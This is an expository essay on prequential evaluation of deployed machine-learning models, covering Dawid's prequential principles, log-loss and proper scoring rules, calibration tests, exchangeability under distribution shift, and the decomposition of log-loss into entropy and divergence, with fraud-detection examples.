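# Prequential scoring of deployed AI systems: what cumulative log-loss shows when the inputs shift

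## Scoring a deployed model one prediction at a time

Prequential scoring judges a forecaster by the forecasts it has actually issued. The forecaster gives a probability for the next outcome, and once the outcome is known, a fixed formula computes a penalty from the two. The penalties are added up in order of time. Statisticians developed the method in the 1980s, largely with weather forecasts in mind, but it suits any source of probabilities whose outcomes eventually become known, including deployed machine-learning models. A running score is attractive for these models because the inputs they receive after launch tend to drift away from their training data. How far the score can show whether a model is still reliable while its inputs change is an open question.

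A bank's fraud detector is a good example of a deployed model. It receives card payments one at a time and gives each a probability of fraud. The bank acts on that probability and later learns whether the payment was fraudulent from whether the cardholder complains. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) compares ways to train fraud detectors on such streams of payments, and describes prequential evaluation as the most common way to measure performance on such streams.

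### The loop and where it comes from

The British statistician Philip Dawid set out the approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), a paper for the 150th anniversary of the Royal Statistical Society. "Prequential" blends "predictive" and "sequential", as Dawid explains in *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a later tutorial.

Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describe the procedure. After seeing outcomes x₁ to xᵢ, the forecaster issues a forecast for outcome i + 1. It then sees that outcome and forecasts the next one. A loss function measures how bad each forecast was given the outcome, and the sum of the losses measures the whole sequence of forecasts. With a deployed model, each step also begins with an input, such as the details of a payment, and the forecast is a probability given that input.

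Each forecast must be on record before anyone sees the outcome, a rule Dawid calls "no peeping". The score depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, not on the theory behind the forecasts or what the forecaster would have said in other circumstances. Dawid made this restriction a principle. It makes the method convenient for large neural networks, since nobody has to understand the network to score it.

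Many machine-learning engineers test the model on each new case and then train it on that case, a procedure they call "test-then-train". If the model's parameters are frozen, they skip the training and score the model in the same way.

Dawid came to the idea through medicine. In the 1970s he belonged to a group of statisticians and physicians who met twice a year at the Royal College of Physicians to discuss how to make the best use of limited medical tests. He told Vovk and Shafer (2023), in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, that a discussion there of probabilistic predictions led him to ask when such numbers make sense and how anyone could test them. His questions led to *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), which takes weather forecasting as its example. It points out that a forecaster issues rain forecasts day by day rather than a year at a time, so each forecast can draw on every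 day before it. Dawid said that this paper made him think seriously about sequence, and that the general approach grew out of it. More broadly, he wanted to make statements that observation can check, rather than inferences about an unknown mean that nobody will ever see.

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* lists related proposals from the same years by Hjorth (1982), under the name "forward validation", and Rissanen (1984).

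### Holdout sets and cross-validation

The usual way to measure a model is with a holdout test set. Developers set aside some cases with known outcomes, train the model on the rest, and test it on the cases it hasn't seen. This gives a fair estimate of performance on similar cases, but future cases may differ. Developers can repeat the test at intervals with fresh cases. However, Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) object in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* that each test is a snapshot, which may not represent the moment before or after it. They generally recommend holdout tests only when both the data and the model are known to be stable. Prequential evaluation tests the model at every step, so a short-lived change cannot fall between two tests.

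As Haug and colleagues also note, prequential scoring includes the early errors of a model that is still learning, so it makes the model look worse than a holdout test would. This drawback mostly does not apply to a model that finished training before launch.

Cross-validation divides a data set into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been tested. Like prequential scoring, it never uses an observation to forecast itself. But it can use two observations to forecast each other, so with time-ordered data, a model trained partly on June may be tested on March. Dawid calls the resulting distortion "indirect substitution bias". Prequential forecasts avoid it because they use only earlier cases to forecast later ones. Cross-validation also needs a complete data set, which is never available in a stream. Haug and colleagues describe a variant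 for streams that runs several copies of a model in parallel, testing some on each new case while training others on it. This variant allows significance tests but takes much more computation. It also still evaluates a way of training models, whereas the bank wants to know about the one model it is running.

### Log-loss, and why honest probabilities minimise it

The penalty for each prediction is the log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. The loss is 0.105 nats if that probability was 0.9, 0.693 if it was 0.5, and 2.303 if it was 0.1. If it was 0, the loss is infinite, and the cumulative loss stays infinite however well the model predicts afterwards.

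Cumulative log-loss is the sum of these losses since monitoring began. Because logarithms turn products into sums, it also equals minus the logarithm of the product of all the issued probabilities. That product is the probability the model gave, one forecast at a time, to the entire run of outcomes. Dividing the cumulative log-loss by the number of cases gives the whole-history average.

Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that, in the words of *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), "honesty is the best policy". Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define these rules through a game. You hold a belief P about an uncertain quantity, you announce a distribution Q, and you receive a penalty that depends on Q and the outcome. The rule is proper if announcing Q = P minimizes your expected penalty under P, and strictly proper if every other announcement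 gives a higher expected penalty.

A case with two outcomes shows why log-loss qualifies. Suppose that the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 and that the forecaster announces q. Nine times in ten the loss is −ln q, and otherwise it is −ln(1 − q), so the expected loss is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.9, where the expected loss is 0.325 nats. The expected loss rises to 0.362 at q = 0.8 and to 0.470 at q = 0.99. At 0.99, the loss of 4.6 nats on each rare "no" outweighs the small reduction in loss on every "yes". The excess over 0.325 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two agree.

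Some plausible penalties encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were 1 − q after a "yes" and q after a "no", where q is the forecast probability of "yes". A forecaster who believed the probability was 0.9 would expect a penalty of 0.9 − 0.8q, which is lowest at q = 1, so it would do best to announce certainty. The Brier score squares the same two amounts, which makes it strictly proper. It never exceeds 1 when there are two possible outcomes, so it penalizes a confident mistake less than log-loss does. Log-loss has the advantage of depending only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, however many others were possible. Dawid and Musio note that it is essentially the only proper score with this property.

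The model in the worked case also serves as the example for everything that follows. In each case, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to one of two possible outcomes, and that outcome occurs 90% of the time. Its average loss is therefore 0.325 nats per case, or about 325 nats over 1,000 cases. About 230 of those nats come from the 100 cases it gets wrong. If its errors are independent, the average over 1,000 cases will usually fall within 0.04 of 0.325.

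This model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so nine in ten of the outcomes to which it gives a probability of 0.9 occur. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk state the simplest version of this requirement for outcomes coded 1 and 0, which is that the average difference between outcome and forecast should shrink towards zero as cases accumulate. This requirement is weak, because a forecaster who said 0.5 every day would meet it if rainy and dry days strictly alternated. Dawid and Vovk therefore extend it to subsets of cases that can be picked out in advance, such as every second day, where the constant forecast fails. Log-loss also penalises the constant forecast, which has a loss of 0.693 nats a day when a forecaster who had noticed the pattern could have a loss near zero.

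### Exchangeability, and three ways for data to shift

So far the example model has operated in conditions that do not change. Exchangeability is a precise term for one kind of sameness. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable, so that the order of the cases carries no information. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack, although they are not independent, because the ace of spades cannot appear twice. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists such sampling without replacement among its examples. A daily record of snowfall in Montreal from January to June is not exchangeable, because a record with all its snow in January is far more probable than the same record reversed.

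*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) notes that deployment often violates exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and gives drift over time as an example. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) factors the joint distribution of the input X and the outcome Y as either P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y), and classifies shifts by the factor that changes.

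| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | The relation of outcome to input, P(Y\|X) | A vision model learns from daytime photographs and then works at night |
| Label shift | The frequencies of the outcomes, P(Y) | The inputs typical of each outcome, P(X\|Y) | A disease becomes rarer while its symptoms stay the same |
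| Concept shift | The relation of outcome to input, P(Y\|X) | Possibly the inputs | The usual word for a soft drink differs from one American region to the next |

The night-time camera example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), and the other two come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of a machine-learning textbook. Definitions of concept drift, in the last row, vary. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* uses the term only when the input distribution stays the same, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies it whenever the relation between input and label changes. The broader definition suits monitoring better because the inputs and the relation often change together in live data.

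The categories of shift also overlap. Suppose fever occurs in 90% of people with some illness and in 10% of people without it. If half of a clinic's patients have the illness, a patient with fever has it with probability 0.9. If the share falls to one in ten, that probability falls to 0.5. This is label shift by definition, but it also changes the correct prediction for a patient with fever, so a model that still predicts 0.9 is now badly wrong.

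Concept shift is the hardest of these changes to detect from the inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats, but the pictures do not change. Inspecting the pictures could not reveal the shift. Scoring predictions against outcomes would reveal it within a few cases, because the log-loss on the same forecast would rise from 0.105 nats to 2.303. This is the main reason to score a model against outcomes as well as monitor its inputs.

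### Performance so far, now and next

From here on, reliability means how good we can expect a model's next predictions to be, in both calibration and expected loss. Meteorologists often use the word for calibration alone. We need the wider sense because a forecaster can be calibrated and still be of little use, for example by giving the yearly frequency of rain as the chance of rain every morning.

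The score is computed from past cases, although the definition concerns future ones. Performance so far is the average of the recorded losses, which anyone with the log can compute exactly. Current performance is the expected loss on a case that arrives under present conditions. Nobody can observe it directly, so it has to be estimated, presumably from the few recent cases available. Future performance is the expected loss on cases still to come, under conditions that may not exist yet.

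Dawid's slides give the basic idea of the method as "Assess our future predictive performance by means of our past predictive performance." Inferring future performance from past performance is safe for the example model in its stable phase. The model has averaged 0.325 nats so far, and it would average the same on today's cases and, if nothing changes, on tomorrow's. But a log of 10,000 cases with that average would look exactly the same if the relation between inputs and outcomes were to change at case 10,001.

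## What prequential scoring assumes, and where exchangeability enters

Prequential scoring does not require exchangeable data. People often suppose it does, probably because well-known guarantees in neighbouring parts of statistics depend on exchangeability. The sum of a model's log-losses is a correct account of how the model did even if its inputs trend, cycle or jump. Statisticians can also test the forecasts against the outcomes without assuming that the order of the cases is irrelevant. As Dawid remarked in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calibration does not need a background of repeated trials under constant conditions. Exchangeability, or another assumption that serves the same purpose, is needed to predict from the log how the model will do on cases it hasn't seen yet.

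### The weak and strong prequential principles

The weak prequential principle is Dawid's rule that only the issued forecasts and the outcomes count. Dawid and Vovk give an example of a criterion that breaks it. Suppose a forecaster is predicting tosses of a bent coin and at first regards every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Before the first toss, the forecaster's probability of heads is 1/2 for every toss, including the thousandth. A critic might therefore compare the overall frequency of heads with 1/2. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the forecaster fails this comparison badly. Yet the issued forecasts were good. After r heads in n tosses, this forecaster gives the next head a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.899 after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses. The critic has used probabilities that nobody issued as forecasts and that nobody could recover from the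 log. The tosses in this example are exchangeable, so the criterion breaks the principle even when exchangeability holds.

To test whether a score is bad enough to count against the forecasts, we need to know how much it would vary if the forecasts were right. That variation could depend on the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every possible sequence of outcomes, and nobody knows the joint distribution of a stream of card payments. The strong prequential principle therefore requires the test to behave the same way under any joint distribution for which the forecasts are right, at least over a long record.

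Some reasonable-looking tests fail this requirement. In another of Dawid and Vovk's examples, two forecasters, here called Anna and Ben, predict a number each day. Anna expects each number to be about half the previous one, while Ben expects it to be about 2 regardless of the past. They issue the same forecast on the first day. Every number then turns out to be 4, and half of 4 is 2, so from the second day on both forecast a bell curve centred on 2 with variance 1. Suppose we test each forecaster by calculating how probable a final number of 4 or more was under their initial beliefs. The probability is 0.00027 for Anna and 0.023 for Ben, so the significance levels differ by a factor of 85 even though the logs are the same. If we test the sum of all the numbers instead of the last one, the difference disappears as the record grows.

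### Dawid's calibration theorem

The central theorem of *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* made tests of this kind possible. It applies to any joint distribution for a sequence of yes/no outcomes. Each forecast p is the probability of "yes" that this distribution gives for the next case, given everything known so far, and each outcome x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Dawid proved that if the outcomes follow that distribution, the average of x − p tends to zero with probability 1.

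The theorem also covers any infinite subsequence, provided we decide whether to include each case before we see its outcome. A bank could select payments above a certain amount, payments its model gave a fraud probability near 0.3, or payments immediately after a confirmed fraud. It could not select the payments that turned out to be fraudulent, because the observed frequency of fraud would then be 100% whatever the forecasts were.

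The proof relies on a property of the differences x − p. If p is the true probability of "yes" given the past, the difference is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

This holds at every step, whatever happened earlier. A running total whose expected next value always equals its current value is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

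The differences are uncorrelated even if the outcomes depend on each other. When the forecaster issues a forecast for case 50, the difference for case 49 is already known and the difference for case 50 has expected value zero, so their product also has expected value zero. The variance of the total is therefore the sum of the separate variances, none of which exceeds 1/4. After n cases the total is typically within about √n/2 of zero and the average within about 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 for 10,000 cases. Dawid's proof shows the stronger result that the average converges to zero with probability 1. It gives the kth selected difference a weight of 1/k, which keeps the variance of the weighted total below π²/24 however many cases there are. No step requires the outcomes to be independent, to keep the same frequency, or to be exchangeable.

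The theorem can expose a forecaster who wrongly assumes exchangeability. Suppose the forecaster from the coin example also uses (r + 1)/(n + 2) to predict rain. It rains on half of all days, but a rainy day follows a rainy day 80% of the time. The forecasts settle near 0.5, which matches the overall frequency, so a test on all days does not reveal the error. Dawid suggests selecting only the cases that follow a "yes", which here are the days after rain. It rains on 80% of those days, but the forecasts for them stay near 0.5.

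### The Z statistic

The theorem describes an infinite record, and a bank has a finite one. The usual finite test divides the total difference by the size it should typically have if the forecasts are right:

Z = Σ(x − p) / √Σp(1 − p).

If each p is the true probability given the past, Z is approximately standard normal once the sum under the root is large, so values beyond ±2 are unusual and values beyond ±3 are rare.

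For the example model, each case adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the sum under the square root. Over 1,000 cases the denominator is √90, or about 9.5. If the outcome occurs 900 times, Z is zero. If it occurs 870 times, Z is −30/9.5, or about −3.2. A deviation at least that large in either direction has a probability of about 1 in 600 if the hypothesis is true.

Dawid and Vovk describe a version of the test in which the tester picks a large number B in advance, waits until Σp(1 − p) exceeds B, and computes Z once. For the example model, B = 90 means waiting for about 1,000 cases. Fixing the number of cases instead would not always work. If a process's outcomes became completely predictable as soon as Z was high, a perfect forecaster would then announce only 0 and 1, every further difference would be zero, and Z would stay high even though the forecasts were perfect. But Σp(1 − p) would also stop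 growing, so a tester waiting for it to exceed B would never compute that Z.

Computing Z after every case and stopping at the first alarming value also fails. By the law of the iterated logarithm, Z eventually passes any fixed threshold even if every forecast is right, as long as Σp(1 − p) grows without bound. Continuous monitoring needs a different kind of test, such as the betting tests described later.

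Testers can also apply Z to parts of the record. If a bank sorts its payments into ten groups by amount and waits for enough evidence in each, it can treat the ten values of Z as independent, add their squares, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Errors in opposite directions, which would cancel in a single Z, all add to this sum.

The same reasoning applies to log-loss. Every probability forecast implies an expected log-loss, which is the average loss if the forecast is right. Recorded loss minus implied loss then has an expected value of zero given the past, just as x − p does. For the example model, 30 additional errors in 1,000 cases, at about 2.2 nats each, raise the cumulative log-loss about 66 nats above the 325 that its forecasts imply. The standard deviation of the total is about 21 nats, and 66/21 is again about 3.2. Log-loss and Z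 are the same test for a model that always gives the same probability. They differ when the forecasts vary, because log-loss gives more weight to errors on confident forecasts.

### A demanding hypothesis

These tests apply whatever the joint distribution is, so they assume very little about the world. But they test a strong hypothesis, that every forecast equals the true probability of the outcome given everything known at the time. Dawid and Vovk illustrate it with what they call collusion, in which someone reads each forecast and then draws the outcome at random with exactly that probability. The tests then keep their properties whatever strategy the forecaster uses.

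"Everything known" can include more than past outcomes. Dawid and Vovk extend their results to forecasts that use other information, such as the temperature when forecasting rain. For a deployed model, this information includes the input. Adding information makes the hypothesis harder to satisfy. Suppose half of the example model's cases are easy, with a true probability of 0.99, and half are hard, with a true probability of 0.81. The model assigns 0.9 to all of them. The outcome occurs about 90% of the time overall, so Z for all 1,000 cases stays near zero. But if the inputs show which cases are hard, a tester can select those 500 in advance. The outcome will occur in about 405 of them, while the forecasts imply 450, so Z is about −6.7.

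The hypothesis can also fail because errors come in bursts. If the true probability of a correct answer given the past is 0.9 in every case, earlier errors do not change the chance of another one, so the errors are independent. This independence follows from the hypothesis and needs no separate assumption. Because this model's forecast is constant, the hypothesis also implies exchangeability, which it does not for a model whose forecasts vary with the past. A fault that causes twenty errors in an afternoon contradicts the hypothesis even if the model is right 90% of the time over the year. Z will then vary more than the normal distribution allows, and the test may reject a model whose long-run calibration is fine.

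Hardly any trained model uses all the available information perfectly, so a tester with enough data and a well-chosen subsequence could probably reject nearly every deployed model. Rejection shows that the probabilities are wrong somewhere, but we have to judge from the size of the gap whether the error matters. If the test does not reject the model, we learn only that the selected cases did not reveal an error.

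Dawid concluded from the theorem that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however much contrary evidence accumulates. He saw this as a difficulty for such a forecaster but not for a constructed system, such as one for medical diagnosis, because people use the system tentatively and will modify or discard it once its predictions clearly conflict with reality. It is sensible to treat a deployed model the same way.

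### From a good record to a reliable model

An engineer who looks at a good log and concludes that the model is reliable relies on three premises:

1. The record is a fair account of the forecasts the model made.
2. Testing the record requires no model of the world.
3. The next cases will resemble the recorded ones.

A fair record includes the awkward cases, and each forecast in it is recorded before the outcome is known. Late or missing outcomes can make a record unfair, and so can leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) describes many forms of temporal leakage, in which information from after a forecast's supposed date reaches the model. For example, a language model that "predicts" last year's election may have read about the result. Exchangeability does not prevent any of these problems, since someone who fills in the forecasts after seeing the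 outcomes can produce a flawless log even from exchangeable data. Nor does a shift in the data make a fair record unfair.

The martingale argument supports the second premise, and it also applies to models whose forecasts are wrong. Suppose the losses are bounded, as they are for the example model. Each case has a true expected loss given the past and the input, though nobody knows it. The recorded loss differs from it by an amount whose expected value is zero. Over a long record, the average recorded loss therefore approaches the average true expected loss on the cases the model faced, even if the expected loss rose and fell many times. So the whole-history average is a sound estimate of performance so far, under any kind of shift.

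Only the premise of resemblance needs exchangeability or a substitute. If past and future cases are jointly exchangeable and the model's parameters are frozen, its losses are exchangeable too. Any future loss then has the same distribution as any past one, and the averages over a long past and a long future will be close. The martingale argument does not provide this connection between the log and the next case.

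A weaker assumption can be enough, such as that the expected loss changes by at most 0.0001 nats from one case to the next. The last 1,000 cases are on average about 500 steps before the next one, so their average expected loss differs from that of the next case by at most about 0.05 nats. For the example model, chance adds an error of about 0.04 nats. If the recent average loss is 0.325 nats, an engineer could reasonably conclude that the expected loss on the next case is below about 0.42 nats.

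A limit on how often sudden changes occur would also help, especially over short horizons. If the chance of a sudden change before the next case is at most 1 in 1,000, then even a change that made the example model wrong every time would raise the expected loss on that case only from 0.325 to 0.327 nats. Over the next 1,000 cases, however, the chance of at least one sudden change could be as high as 63%, so a log can support a confident prediction about the next hour but almost none about the next year.

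These limits must come from knowledge of the process that produces the cases. An engineer may know, for example, that the bank's customers change slowly, or that fraudsters usually need weeks to develop a new method. A log with no sign of change makes such a limit more plausible but cannot establish it. The statistician Joseph Kadane made the underlying point, in a comment printed with *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, that no finite run of data constrains what happens in the infinite limit. Paleka and colleagues found the same weakness in evaluations of language models as forecasters. Even apart from leakage, performance in the evaluation may not carry over to real-world forecasting.

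### Tools that bring the assumption in

In practice the assumption of resemblance often arrives unnoticed, inside a statistical tool that someone has attached to the log.

Conformal p-values are the clearest example of a method that relies on exchangeability. The tester scores how strange each case is, for instance by its log-loss, and ranks the newest case among all the cases so far. If the cases are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to hold any rank, so (ignoring ties) it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the strangest of 100. Conformal prediction uses such ranks to build sets of possible outcomes that contain the true one with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds under exchangeability, as Datta, Polson and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025), although engineers often call the method "distribution-free". *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*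 (2025) adds that covariate and label shift often break exchangeability with the held-out data, in ways that are hard to foresee.

Prequential p-values do not need exchangeability. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the tester records where the outcome falls within the forecast distribution, for example at its 30th percentile. Dawid and Vovk note that if the forecasts are right, these positions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the joint distribution. Ng and Ciletti (2026), in *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, use both prequential and conformal p-values to monitor Context Tree Weighting, a method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence by averaging over many models. Having both is useful because they test different things. If fraud rises every December and a model forecasts the rise correctly, conformal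 p-values may show that December differs from November, while prequential p-values should show no problem with the forecasts.

Confidence intervals for the average loss are easier to misread. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the mean of bounded, independent observations. For 1,000 losses of the example model, the 95% interval is the recorded average plus or minus 0.094 nats. A version for martingales gives the same width without assuming independence, but its interval covers the average of the expected losses over those 1,000 cases. Suppose the model had been right 90% of the time in the first 500 cases and 80% in the rest. Its expected loss would have been 0.325 nats and then 0.545, and the interval would be centred near 0.435, which describes neither half. Treating the interval as a forecast requires assuming that past and future cases share a single mean.

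Many Bayesian dashboards assume exchangeability when they estimate a single error rate. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no outcomes behaves as if someone had picked an unknown rate θ once and then drawn every outcome independently at that rate. Using a Bayesian mixture of such independent models is therefore equivalent to assuming exchangeability. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Predictive Coherence and the Moment Hierarchy*, show that the mean of the distribution for θ determines the probability for the next case but not the joint probability for two or more cases. If an error rate is known to be 10%, the chance of ten cases without an error is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the mean is still 10%, but the chance is 55%.

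Recalibration involves a similar assumption. If events that a model gave a 30% chance occurred only 20% of the time, an engineer may decide to read its next "30%" as 20%. Dawid pointed out that such corrections treat all events with the same stated probability as exchangeable. After the inputs shift, the correction can be wrong.

### Frozen Priors

A method that is prequential in spirit can still depend heavily on this kind of assumption. *Frozen Priors, Fluid Forecasts* (Ruiz-Mazo and Garg, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, offers a method for estimating a deployed model's alert rate, average log-loss or similar measure from only a few real cases. The method supplements those cases with samples from a frozen, pretrained generative model, and a rule called a Dirichlet schedule sets the mixture. In the standard form of such a rule, the generator counts as a fixed number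 of imaginary cases. If that number is 20, the generator has half the weight when there are 20 real cases and a tenth when there are 180. Ruiz-Mazo and Garg choose their single tuning parameter to balance the noise of a small sample against the mismatch between generator and data.

The method measures uncertainty by simulating future cases. It draws a case from the current mixture, adds it to the data, updates the mixture, and repeats. Running this simulation many times gives a range of values for the long-run measure, known as a martingale posterior. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2022) introduced this approach for independent draws from one distribution, the setting that corresponds to exchangeable Bayesian models.

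Each simulated case can move the forecast up or down, but the expected change is zero, so the simulated future has no trend. Suppose the mixture gives an alert a probability q and has a total weight of 40, half real and half imaginary. After one simulated case x, coded 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise, the new probability is (40q + x)/41. Since the computer drew an alert with probability q, the expected new probability is (40q + q)/41, which equals q.

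*TabMGP* (2025), which applies martingale posteriors to tables of data, explains that this property is equivalent to the data being conditionally identically distributed, meaning that the next case and every later case have the same distribution given the data so far. This condition is weaker than exchangeability, and it is sufficient, though not necessary, for a martingale posterior to exist. Bissiri and Borrotti (2026), who trace the approach's motivation to Dawid's prequential work, also rely on it for generative classifiers. The condition still excludes any foreseeable change. If fraud is going to rise in December, then in November the next payment and a payment six weeks later do not have the same distribution.

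Ruiz-Mazo and Garg report strong results for small samples. With 20 samples on GPT-2, an older language model, their intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples only the observed cases. They tested the method on one collection of Wikipedia text and two of images. If the 20 samples are random draws from such a collection, they are exchangeable with the rest of it, so the 90% figure is evidence that the method works when data are scarce, but not that it works when they shift.

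Ruiz-Mazo and Garg describe their uncertainty estimates as valid "under the deployed forecasting rule". This is the condition that matters for monitoring, because the simulation covers only the futures that the mixture itself can generate. They also provide finite-time guarantees on drift for bounded scores, a class that excludes log-loss unless something keeps the model's probabilities away from zero. Since the simulated cases come from the mixture, these guarantees presumably limit how far its forecasts can move, but they don't constrain fraudsters who change their methods. A bank could use the method to learn how uncertain its average loss is after 20 payments, but it would need another reason to believe that next month's payments will be like them.

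## What a rise in log-loss means

Suppose the example model's average log-loss rises from 0.325 to 0.611 nats per case. The model may have become worse, or it may be doing just as well on harder cases. The average alone does not show which. To find out, we need to know the components of log-loss and usually need a second forecaster for comparison.

### One number for the whole sequence

Cumulative log-loss, as explained earlier, is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual outcomes. The chain rule of probability shows why that product is the probability of the whole sequence:

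p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor on the right is the probability that the model gave, one step ahead, to the outcome that occurred. If a model gave the actual outcomes of three cases probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it gave the sequence a probability of 0.081. The negative natural logarithm of 0.081 is 2.51, which is the sum of the log-losses for the three cases (0.105, 0.105 and 2.303). A deployed model sees an input before each forecast, so each factor also depends on the inputs up to that point. The model gives no probability to the inputs, so a strange input adds little to the score if the model predicts its outcome well.

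Cumulative log-loss, measured in bits, is also the ideal length of a message that encodes the outcomes. Suppose one office of a bank wants to send a list of outcomes to another office, which already has the inputs and a copy of the model. An efficient code uses shorter strings for more probable outcomes. The ideal length for an outcome of probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at 1/2 and two bits at 1/4. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, comes within about two bits of the ideal total for the whole sequence. The receiver decodes one outcome, runs the model to get the next forecast, and uses that forecast to decode the next outcome.

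One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the example model's cumulative log-loss of 325 nats over 1,000 cases is about 469 bits. A plain list of the same 1,000 yes/no outcomes takes 1,000 bits. A rise in log-loss means that the model's predictions compress the outcomes less well.

### Entropy and divergence

Let pₖ be the true probability of outcome k and qₖ the probability that the model gives it. The expected log-loss splits into two parts:

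−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ).

The entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, is the expected loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and no forecaster can expect a lower loss. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), is the extra expected loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. The expected loss under every proper scoring rule splits in a similar way. For squared error, as *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) notes, the two parts are the variance of the outcome and the squared bias of the forecast.

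Suppose the example model goes through two bad phases. In the harder phase, it lowers its probability to 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. In the overconfident phase, it still assigns a probability of 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time.

| Phase | Probability given | Share right | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.9 | 90% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Harder | 0.7 | 70% | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
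| Overconfident | 0.9 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |

The loss nearly doubles in the harder phase even though the model remains calibrated. In the overconfident phase it rises by 0.44 nats, about 0.29 because the cases are harder and 0.154 because the model doesn't lower its confidence. Lowering the forecasts to 0.7 would remove only the 0.154.

With two possible outcomes, entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the average loss stays above 0.693, difficulty alone cannot explain it, and a forecaster who always said 0.5 would do better. The loss in the overconfident phase is above this limit, so encoding 1,000 outcomes with the model's forecasts would take 1,103 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for listing them directly. An average below the limit could reflect difficulty alone or also include model error. If the model still gave 0.9 and was right 77% of the time, its loss would be 0.611,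 the same as in the harder phase, but 0.071 of that would come from the model's own error.

The forecasts in the log help separate these cases, because a forecast of 0.7 implies an expected loss of 0.611 and a forecast of 0.9 implies only 0.325. *Calibeating* (2022) computes the separation on an actual sequence by grouping cases by forecast and comparing each group's forecast with how often the outcome occurred in that group. The divergence between the two is the calibration part of the log-loss, and the rest is the refinement part. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) shows that the same split works for every proper scoring rule. The split is arithmetic, so it needs no assumption about true probabilities. If the log holds 1,000 forecasts of 0.9 and 700 were right, calibration accounts for 0.154 nats per case and refinement for 0.611.

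But refinement can also include errors by the model. In the earlier example, half the cases had a true probability of 0.99 and half 0.81, and a model that gave 0.9 to all of them was calibrated overall. A forecaster who used the inputs to tell the halves apart would average 0.271 nats instead of 0.325, so about a sixth of the calibrated model's loss was avoidable. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) conclude in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that, because a calibrated system can still be of little use, developers should use calibration measures to diagnose and repair a model, and expected proper scores to judge how good it is.

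The harder phase might therefore have two explanations, even though the model is calibrated. The cases may be unpredictable for anyone, or the model may not be using information that would determine many of the outcomes.

### Excess loss over a reference forecaster

Nobody can read the entropy off the log, because nobody knows the true probabilities. We can, however, compare the model with a reference forecaster on the same cases. If the reference gives probabilities r, the expected excess loss is

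[entropy + divergence of q from p] − [entropy + divergence of r from p].

Subtracting the reference's loss from the model's cancels the entropy, so harder cases no longer affect the comparison. If the reference gives a probability of 0.7 in both bad phases, the model's excess loss is zero in the harder phase and 0.154 nats per case in the overconfident phase.

Dawid points out in his slides that the cumulative excess is a log likelihood ratio, and that this gives likelihood a use even if neither model is true. After 1,000 overconfident cases, an excess of 154 nats means the reference gave the actual outcomes a probability e¹⁵⁴ times as high as the model did. With these numbers, the expected excess already reaches two standard errors after about 65 cases.

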